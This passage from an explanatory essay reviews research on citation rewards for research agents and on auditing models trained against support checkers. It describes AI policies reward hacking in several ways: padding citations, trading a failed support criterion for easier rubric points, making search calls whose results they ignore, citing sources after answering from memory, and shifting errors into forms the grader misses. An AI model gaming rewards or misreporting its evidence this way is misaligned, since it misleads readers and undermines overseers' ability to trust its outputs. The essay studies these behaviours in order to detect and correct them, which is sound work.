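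Testing each citation catches padding, but it takes more verdicts. For a claim that cites one supporting paper and four padding papers, ALCE's method needs ten verdicts instead of one: one on all five papers together, five on the papers alone, and four on what remains when each padding paper is removed. ALCE's test also flags some useful citations, so a heavy penalty would make the policy less likely to cite a second good source. A developer could limit both problems by testing only claims with several citations and keeping the penalty small.

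Su and colleagues' other citation rewards check whether references exist. A program compares every reference in a review with the agent's search logs and deducts a full point if any don't match. The average score on this test rose from −0.82 before training to 0.86 after. If a review without mismatches earns +1, the share of such reviews rose from about 9% to 93%. This large improvement doesn't show whether the references support the reviewers' criticisms.

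The trained model also learned the counting rules. It earned a full point when its number of search steps was within the target range, and it averaged 1.0000 for this on the test set, so it must have met the target almost every time. A policy could learn to stay under a citation ratio just as well.

### Trading a failed criterion for easier ones

When a rubric adds up points, a policy can fail the support criterion and make up the loss on easier criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured this kind of trade in medical advice. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with a rubric of separately scored criteria, then scored it on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage measured how well it met rubric criteria like those used in training, and appropriateness measured how well it met physician-written criteria held out of training.

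Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given the prompt "My baby has a fever," the trained model produced nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. One criterion was that the response should not bury the referral in a long text.

The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers and measured how the training reward changed. Naming a concrete item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as paraphrasing an answer changed it. Before training, a developer could run a similar test on citations by removing the one source that supports an answer's main claim and adding a famous but irrelevant paper.

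Their remedy, ProRubric, puts the criteria into groups and gives points for a group only if the answer meets all of its criteria. If $q_i$ is 1 when the answer meets criterion $i$ and 0 when it does not, the score for group $I_k$ is

$$s_k = \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i$$

The group's weight is the sum of its criteria's weights. Each group also has a failure clause, which describes a fault, such as delaying urgent care. An answer with that fault receives no points for the group.

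Suppose a rubric for research answers has four equally weighted criteria: the answer cites a credible source for its main claim, the source supports that claim, the answer defines its terms, and it ends with a summary. An answer that fails only the support criterion gets 0.75 if the points are added. If the first two criteria form one group and the last two another, and a group earns points only when both of its criteria are met, the answer gets 0.5 because the credible source no longer earns anything.

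ProRubric raised appropriateness to 36.8 and coverage to 35.0. This was better than adding up points, but its answers were still much less appropriate than the untrained model's. Grouping the original criteria without rewriting them recovered a third of the lost appropriateness, so how the points are combined explains part of the loss, but something else must explain most of it. Shortening the answers by 42% did not help.

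Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, use a stricter rule for questions about images. They mark some criteria as essential, and an answer that fails one of these, or only partly meets two, gets no reward. The answer in the example would score 0 if support for the main claim were essential. Their full method beat training on final answers alone by an average of 0.8 to 1.7 points across 15 benchmarks, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rule. Neither remedy has a published test on citations.

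Both can leave the policy with little to learn from. If an answer has an independent 50% chance of meeting each of four criteria, it meets all four only 6% of the time. A group of eight answers then has a 60% chance of containing none that meet all four, in which case the policy learns nothing from that criterion group under GRPO.

Strict rules also magnify the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly rejects 10% of good citations, a rule requiring all ten claims in a well-supported report to pass would accept the report only 35% of the time. It is safer to require support for one or two central claims and average over the rest.

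### Searching without using the results

*Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines tool-call hacking as reward hacking in which an agent earns high rewards for correctly formatted tool calls and right answers, although its reasoning does not depend on what the tools return. A model that can answer without searching can run any search, ignore the results and still get full marks.

They describe two signs of the problem: the agent uses the same tool for almost everything, or its reasoning stays the same when someone changes the content of the search results. The second is much better evidence, because an agent can have good reasons to prefer one tool.

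Their training method is also called Proof-of-Use. After each search, the agent has to state whether the results were helpful and, if so, list the identifiers of the documents it will use. It earns +1 for the step if three conditions hold, and −1 otherwise:

- The format is correct.
- A "yes" comes with at least one identifier, and a "no" comes with none.
- Every identifier belongs to a document that the search returned.

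This is an existence check, so the night-shift paper would pass if the agent had found it. An agent that answered "no" after every search would also earn +1 each time.

A second reward tests whether the verdict depends on the documents. The training program picks one search step from each answer. If the agent said "yes", the program replaces the text of the cited documents with snippets on unrelated topics and measures how the probability of "yes" changes. If $q$ is the original probability and $q'$ the new one, the reward is

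$$R_{\text{test}} = q - q'$$

A model whose confidence drops from 0.9 to 0.2 after the replacement earns 0.7, while one that stays just as confident earns nothing. If the agent said "no", the program replaces a document with text that a language model wrote to look relevant, and rewards a rise in the probability of "yes".

The third reward is for the final answer. At first it depends mostly on whether the cited evidence supports the answer, but as the agent improves, it depends more on whether the answer is correct. The total reward is the average of the three.

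The replacement test has three weaknesses. First, a model that only recognizes topics would pass, because the replacement text is about a different topic. Replacing the nurse survey with the night-shift paper would be a harder test, but the developer would need a supply of documents that are on topic and don't support the claim. The test also measures only the agent's verdicts on the documents, so an agent could judge them accurately and still answer from memory. Finally, the test for "no" verdicts rewards the agent for finding invented text helpful even if it is false, which could make the agent easier to mislead.

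Each test takes less computation than writing a new answer, because the program reuses stored results and runs the model only on the last part of the input, but another language model has to write the false evidence. Running two tests per answer instead of one made training more stable and improved the final accuracy.

Ma and colleagues compared their Proof-of-Use agent with one that had the same tools but earned rewards only for format and correct answers. Theirs was 4 to 11 percentage points more accurate on each of seven question sets, according to an LLM judge. The gain can't all be attributed to the replacement test, because the method also includes other rewards and worked examples from GPT-5.

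The evidence that Proof-of-Use reduces tool-call hacking is weaker. The comparison agent sent 94.6% of its calls to web search and only 3.2% to the page-reading tool, while the Proof-of-Use agent used its tools more evenly. In one example, Ma and colleagues replaced the search results with the single word "content". The agent trained without Proof-of-Use wrote that it had found the information it wanted, while the Proof-of-Use agent marked the results as unhelpful and tried another tool. Ma and colleagues report seeing this pattern consistently but give no rate, and they don't measure how often citations influenced the agents' answers before or after training.

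### Correct citations to sources the model did not use

If a model answers from memory and then finds a document that agrees, the citation gets a full score on a support check. DR Tulu's reward encourages this, because a true claim that needs a source scores 0 without a citation and 1 with any document that supports it. Wallat and colleagues argue that a model answering from memory should cite itself or omit the citation.

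They propose two conditions for a faithful citation. If someone changes the relevant information in the cited document, the model should change its statement or base it on something else. If someone adds irrelevant material, the citation should stay where it was as long as the answer is the same. The replacement test in Proof-of-Use is related to the first condition, and their own experiment with planted phrases tests the second.

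Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated that experiment with smaller models. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added four words from the answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but now cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still there.

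They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and three search agents that other researchers had trained from it with rewards for correct answers. All four models received the same five passages for each question. The table shows how often a citation moved to a passage that the answer had not cited before, after they had planted four words in it:

| Question set | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
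|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Training on correct answers didn't remove the habit. R-Search scored slightly worse than the original model on all four sets, but the study could reliably detect only differences of about 7 points or more. The agents' rewards also didn't depend on citations, so the results don't show what a reward for support would do.

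Khan and Bhuyan found that about 13% of citations on the three sets of questions drawn from Wikipedia moved when someone planted words elsewhere. They conclude that roughly one in seven citations on those questions is unfaithful, but the experiment doesn't quite show that. The model may well have used the article about Heath Ledger the first time, and a citation that stays in place may point to an article the model never needed.

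Khan and Bhuyan's main improvement was to run the same test without planted words. Wallat and colleagues had also planted phrases in documents that the answer already cited for another statement, and their model cited these documents in 55% of cases. When Khan and Bhuyan tried this, the rate was between 79% and 90% with the planted words but 100% without them, because they had chosen documents that the answer already cited. A high rate in this version therefore means little unless researchers count only citations on the statement they copied the words from. When Khan and Bhuyan did so, planting the words raised the rate by 11 to 20 points.

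A developer could reward faithfulness directly by changing each cited document, running the model again and checking whether the statement or its citation changes. For an answer with 36 citations, this would take 36 more runs. The result can also be ambiguous, because a model may keep a true statement when another document supports it. Testing faithfulness only occasionally takes much less compute, and Khan and Bhuyan ran their whole study on free GPUs. If readers only need to know whether the source supports the claim, the developer can reasonably leave faithfulness out of the reward.

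### One-sided, false and unreadable sources

A report can mislead even when every citation in it is correct and faithful. Suppose there are ten surveys on whether nurses who walk sleep better, and four found a link while six did not. A report that cites only those four gets perfect citation recall and precision, because the support check covers only the sources that are cited.

This can happen without any intention to mislead. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) points out that an agent's early findings affect what it searches for next, which documents it chooses and when it stops. The documents it reads are therefore a selective sample. If the agent finds two positive surveys first, it may search for reasons why walking helps and never find the negative surveys.

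The paper proposes Causal Evidence Selection Correction (CESS). It estimates which way the evidence points across a whole pool of candidate documents, using only the documents the agent read. In the nurse example, if each survey scores 1 for finding a link and 0 for not finding one, the average over all ten is 0.4, but an agent that read the four positive surveys and one negative one would get 0.8. CESS is meant to bring the estimate closer to 0.4. When the agent could never have reached some of the documents, it gives a range instead of a single number.

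On questions from medical systematic reviews, CESS reduced the average error by 9.2% compared with averaging the documents read. The estimate also changed 39.4% less when the search ranked the documents in opposite ways. On the recorded searches of a public research agent, the two reductions were 60.1% and 87.2%. The 9.2% improvement is small, and CESS can only correct for documents in the candidate pool, so it can't recover the negative surveys if the pool leaves them out.

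A single false source can do similar damage. *DRNoise* (2026) tested research agents by adding one plausible document with a false conclusion. The agents often adopted that conclusion, even on tasks they had previously solved, and sometimes after finding decisive evidence against it. A claim based on the false document would pass a support check because the document does support it. Stronger verification and easier access to true evidence recovered a substantial part, but not all, of the lost accuracy.

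Some evaluations also score the kind of evidence an answer cites. Shao and colleagues tested DR Tulu and other agents on 47 questions about disease-causing gene variants. Besides correctness and support, they scored whether the cited statements contained the type of evidence the question asked for, such as laboratory tests on patients' cells. They also scored whether the answer described how its sources relate to or contradict each other. The evidence-type score would penalize an answer that cited a weak type of study. The score for relating sources requires only one such statement, so a policy trained on it could learn to add a sentence like "These findings are consistent with earlier work" to every report.

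Their instructions for checking support have another gap. If only a source's title is available, the judge should count the source as supporting the claim when the title suggests that it is relevant. The night-shift paper could pass this way. A policy trained against such a judge could score well by citing documents that the judge can't open, although nobody has reported this. A separate verdict for unreadable sources would prevent it, as long as that verdict earns no reward. Training would then discourage the policy from citing paywalled papers, even when one is the best source.

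## Auditing a model that was trained against the check

Training a policy against a support check teaches it what that check accepts, so a high score from the same check is weak evidence that the policy's citations support its claims. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* shows the same problem with rubric scores more generally. When GPT-4o-mini was the training grader, its score peaked at or near the last checkpoint, while the score from a panel of three stronger models, each from a different company, peaked around the middle of training.

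Testing the grader before training would have given little warning. On the untrained model's medical answers, the grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of the criteria and wrongly credited about 10%. By the end of training, most of the grader's new credits were wrong, although that share isn't directly comparable with the 10%.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A model writes 1,000 citations, and 150 of them fail to support their claims. The checker catches 75% of the failures and wrongly flags 10% of the good citations, so it flags

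$$0.75 \times 150 + 0.10 \times 850 = 112.5 + 85 \approx 198$$

Only 57% of those flags are real failures, and an auditor who counted every flag as a failure would report a failure rate of 19.8% instead of the true 15%.

There is a standard correction for this, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to LLM judges. Let $\theta$ be the true failure rate, $p$ the share of citations flagged, $q_1$ the share of failures that the checker catches, and $q_0$ the share of good citations that it passes. Flags come from caught failures and from false alarms, so

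$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

Solving for $\theta$, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does, and putting in the numbers gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_1 + q_0 - 1} = \frac{0.1975 + 0.90 - 1}{0.75 + 0.90 - 1} = 0.15$$

Now suppose the developer trains the model against this checker. The model still writes 150 bad citations, but they have shifted into forms that the checker catches only 20% of the time.

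| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Bad citations | 150 | 150 |
| Bad citations flagged | 112.5 | 30 |
| Good citations flagged | 85 | 85 |
| All flags | 198 | 115 |
| Failure rate after correction with the old error rates | 15% | 2.3% |
| Bad citations among those the checker passed | 4.7% | 13.6% |

The corrected figure now makes it look as if training removed about 85% of the failures, when it removed none. Even the uncorrected 11.5% is more accurate.

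An auditor could notice the change by reading citations that the checker passed. As the last row shows, about 5 in 100 of these would be bad before training and about 14 in 100 afterwards. An auditor who read only the flagged citations would miss this increase.

Measuring the error rates again after training solves the problem in principle, since using the new catch rate of 20% brings the corrected failure rate back to 15%. But the denominator, the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate, is now only 0.10, so small errors in measuring either rate change the result a lot. If the auditor estimates the false-alarm rate as 9% instead of 10%, the corrected failure rate is 22.7%, and at 11% it is 5.6%. Before training, the same errors would have given 16.3% and 13.7%.

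Having people read citations from both groups is safer than using the formula. If they read all 115 flagged citations and a random 200 of the other 885, they should find about 30 failures in the first group and 27 in the second. Scaling up the second group gives $30 + 27 \times 885/200 \approx 149$ failures, or 15%, give or take about 4 points. A random sample of 315 citations from the full set would be at least as precise, because a checker this poor adds almost no information.

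I know of no published measurement of a support checker's catch rate before and after a model trained against it, so the fall from 75% to 20% may overstate or understate the real effect. A model can lower the catch rate without inventing new kinds of bad citation, just by writing more of the kinds the checker already missed. The rubric-trained policies similarly led their weak graders to make more of the same mistakes.

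### Real cases of error rates that did not transfer

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the same correction on GPT-5.4's judgments of whether points from different reviewers were similar. The error rates came from 164 hand-labeled pairs, and the correction covered 65,704 pairs. As the paper notes, the correction assumes that the error rates are the same across the whole set. That assumption is reasonable when nobody has optimized the text against the judge.

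The assumption can fail badly even between two ordinary models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate, but it appeared 12.7 points less accurate based on the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates widened that apparent deficit to 33 points.

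The reason was that the judge graded Gemma 3's answers much less reliably than Qwen 2.5's. Fiedler measures this reliability with Youden's $J$, the formula's denominator, $q_1 + q_0 - 1$. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. $J$ was 0.09 for Gemma 3 and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5. In the invented example, it falls from 0.65 to 0.10. Fiedler recommends measuring $J$ separately for each model, reporting the difference with a confidence interval, and weakening the conclusion if the difference is large. For an audit, the checkpoints before and after training should count as two models.

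Naboulsi's study of fabricated references had a similar problem. At first, it accepted every reference that a program found in scholarly or legal databases. In a pilot, this step had a disagreement rate of 4.3%. In the main study, which used different models, a blind hand-check of 20 accepted references found that 8 (40%) were fabricated. The sample is small, but even the low end of the confidence interval (22% to 61%) is above the 8% limit set in advance.

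Naboulsi therefore had an LLM judge re-examine 6,852 accepted references, all from answers whose result could still change. The judge called 26.8% of them fabricated. Among answers that cited references, the share with at least one fabricated reference rose from 50.6% to 56.3%. These checks tested whether references exist, but a check of whether they support the claim could go wrong in the same way if it is tested on one model and reused on another.

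### The audit procedure

1. Write new questions that played no part in training the policy or tuning the judge. Collect answers from the checkpoint before training and the one after. Count the uncited claims too, because a model can lower its failure rate by citing only the easy ones.
2. Choose a judge from a different model family than the training grader, or several judges from different families.
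3. Give the judge and the human readers the full text of each source, and save a dated copy. Put sources that nobody could open in a category of their own.
4. Have people read a random sample of the flagged citations and of the passed ones, shuffled together and without the judge's verdicts. At least two people should read some of the same citations, to show how often they disagree.
5. Count each kind of failure separately: wrong source, on topic but unsupporting, partly supporting, overstated and contradicted. Count padding too, which requires looking at all the citations on a claim together.
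6. Mix a fixed set of already labeled citations into every batch, to test whether the judge has changed.

Using a judge from a different model family reduces the risk of shared blind spots but doesn't remove it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that its panel might share some blind spots with the graders it was checking, so human readers are needed too.

The separate counts matter because training can replace one kind of failure with another. If 60 wrong-source and 90 overstated citations became 5 wrong-source and 145 overstated, the total would stay at 150, but the failures would be much harder for a reader to spot.

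The human-labeled sample also needs enough bad citations. In Naboulsi's first validation, the checking system matched the human labels on 96% of 50 references, but 88% of the references were real, so a program that always answered "real" would have scored 88%. A second sample of 150 included more suspected fabrications. After weighting to match the full set, the system scored 71.9% on this sample, and the program that always answered "real" would have scored 54.6%. One person did all the labeling, so we can't tell from the study how often a second reader would have disagreed.

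Citations in the same answer tend to share faults, for example when the model has misread one source and cited it five times. The margin of error should therefore come from resampling whole answers, not single citations.

A full audit at every checkpoint would take too much work. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* proposes a signal for when to stop training that needs no outside judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and a program measures how much less probable those answers become when the rubric is removed. This gap shrinks as the policy learns the rubric. With the weak grader, the gap stopped shrinking in the middle of training, within 100 steps of when the panel's scores peaked. The signal could help a developer choose which checkpoints to audit, though the paper didn't test it on citations.

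### When the judge changes

A judge can also drift while the model under audit stays the same. Naboulsi's judge used web search to examine 31,980 references, and partway through the run its lookups got worse. The records had no timestamps, so Naboulsi divided the run by the order of the verdicts in the output file:

| Part of the run | References | Judged without any lookup | Called real | Called fabricated | Called unverifiable |
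|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 16,500 | 1.6% | 46.4% | 36.9% | 16.7% |
| Degraded | 7,500 | 12.9% | 37.1% | 49.1% | 13.8% |
| Recovered | 7,980 | 1.1% | 43.2% | 49.8% | 7.1% |

The references had hardly changed. The mix of models, questions and prompts in each part was within 1.3 percentage points of the overall mix. But on questions with well-known sources, the share of references called real fell from 66.2% to 54.9% between the first two parts. The obvious explanation is that the judge couldn't access the evidence and labeled real works as fabricated.

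That can't be the whole explanation, because the share of references called fabricated did not return to its earlier level when the lookups recovered. The share had also risen among references the judge did look up, from 37.5% to 52.4%.

To tell whether the judge or the material had changed, Naboulsi had it judge 500 of the same references again, with identical prompts, after the lookups recovered. Of the 112 it had called fabricated in the degraded part, it now called only 3 real. This doesn't prove that the other 109 were fabricated, because the judge was still calling references fabricated more often than it had early on. Of the 46 early references it had first called unverifiable, it now called 29 fabricated. The judge seems to have become quicker to call references fabricated when it couldn't trace them, but the study doesn't establish why.

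Naboulsi tested whether the drift had affected some prompts or training stages more than others, which could have created false differences between them. Comparing the parts of the run showed no such effect, but a test based on the amount of lookup did, mainly for the prompt that let models admit uncertainty. Naboulsi did not adjust the main results for the drift, and the re-examination of accepted references corrected a different error. The comparisons between models are therefore more trustworthy than the absolute rates.

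An auditor can detect this kind of drift sooner with the fixed set of labeled citations. If the judge flags 20 of them in January and 32 in March, the judge has changed, since the citations are the same. It helps to keep two such sets. One should use saved copies of the sources, so that only a change in the judge can alter its verdicts. The other should fetch the sources from the web each time, to reveal failed lookups.

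### Records that make an audit cheaper

Most of the human work in an audit goes into finding the passage that a claim depends on. At ten minutes each, 300 citations would take 50 hours to read. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, February 2026) proposes that research agents record the link between each claim and its evidence while they write.

The record is a graph. Each source has an entry with its address, an excerpt and the time of retrieval. Each claim has an entry with its wording and its place in the report. Entries for reasoning steps link the sources to the claims. Each link has a type, such as "supports" or "contradicts", and each "supports" link has a score from 0 to 1 for how strongly the evidence entails the step or claim it supports. In the nurse example, an auditor could follow the links from "Daily walking improves sleep" to the survey's sentence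 about reported sleep and see the overstatement without searching the paper.

Rasheed and colleagues propose four measures for such records:

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | The share of claims with a complete path back to sources |
| Provenance soundness | The share of claim-source pairs whose entailment score is above a threshold |
| Contradiction transparency | The share of conflicts between sources that the report discloses |
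| Audit effort | The average number of minutes an expert needs to verify a claim |

Contradiction transparency would penalize a one-sided report that omits unfavorable surveys the agent has read. But it counts conflicts among sources in the record, so it can't reveal a survey the agent never retrieved.

They respond to the objection that such graphs take too many resources by arguing that automated checks take milliseconds per claim. That is plausible for checking whether a link exists, but checking whether the passage supports the claim still takes a model or a person. If the entailment scores come from the training grader, the record repeats that grader's mistakes. They also suggest estimating audit effort from the number of steps and sources behind a claim. Rewarding low estimates would encourage a policy to record fewer steps and sources.

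The agent also writes its own records, so it can answer from memory and attach a convenient passage afterward, or choose an excerpt that leaves out the study's limits. A program can verify that the excerpt appears in the saved source, but an auditor still has to read the surrounding text for a sample of claims. The records should make the auditor's reading faster, and the most useful test would be to time auditors with and without them.

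### What readers do with citations

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized experiment on whether citations raise trust. In March 2024, 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. The answers had zero, one or five citations. Some people saw links that a search engine had returned for the answer, and others saw links from other people's questions.

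Citations raised readers' trust even when they were random, though random ones raised it less. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. Nobody checked whether the search engine's links supported the answers, so the experiment compares links that were probably on topic with random links like the ship-hull paper. It doesn't show whether readers would notice the problem with a citation like the night-shift paper.

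Participants checked citations, by hovering over a number to see the web address, on only 9.8% of the answers that had them. Answers with random citations that participants checked scored 7.55 on average, no better than the 7.73 for answers without citations. The address alone may have revealed the bad links, but people who already doubted an answer may also have been more likely to check.

Studies of which answer people prefer give mixed results:

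- In *Search Arena* (2025), irrelevant citations went with higher preference almost as strongly as supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.
- In *SciArena* (2025), where people compare answers about scientific literature, users clearly preferred citations that supported the text.
- *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that human judges favored more varied citations but fewer in total. They also penalized mismatches between the citations in the text and the reference list, which a reader can spot without opening anything.

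None of these comparisons randomized the citations, so answers with better citations may have been better in other ways too. Still, training a model on votes like those in Search Arena could reward irrelevant citations.

People seldom open cited sources. The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link* describes browsing data from 900 US adults in March 2025, covering nearly 69,000 Google searches. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports that only 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview led to a click on a cited source. According to Pew Research Center, people also clicked ordinary results less often when an overview appeared, on 8% of visits compared with 15% without one. Many searches are too trivial to need checking, so not clicking isn't always a mistake.

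*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that chatbot users interacted with references somewhat more. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering over references and 12% for clicking on them. User satisfaction stayed high even for systems with less accurate references.

Researchers skip checks too. In the *GhostCite* (2026) survey, 39 of 94 authors admitted to copying reference entries without checking them, and 13 of 75 admitted to citing AI-suggested papers they hadn't read. Of the 30 reviewers surveyed, 23 said they don't check references thoroughly.

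### Checking one cited claim

A reader with time for only one check should choose the claim that matters most to the decision at hand. The quickest tests come first:

1. Open the source and compare its title, authors and year with the citation. This takes seconds and would have exposed the eye study cited for vaccine efficacy.
2. Search the full text for the claim's main number or most unusual term, and read the paragraph around it. A missing detail in the abstract proves nothing.
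3. Compare the numbers and the direction of the result, such as "better" or "worse" sleep.
4. Check who took part, what the researchers measured, whether they could show cause and effect, and how certain they were. Most overstatements appear here.
5. If the claim has several citations, check whether one source supports all of it, or which source supports each part. Ignore the number of references.
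6. If the sources don't support the claim, look for one that does before rejecting it, because the writer may have cited the wrong paper for a true statement. For an important decision, also search for evidence against the claim.
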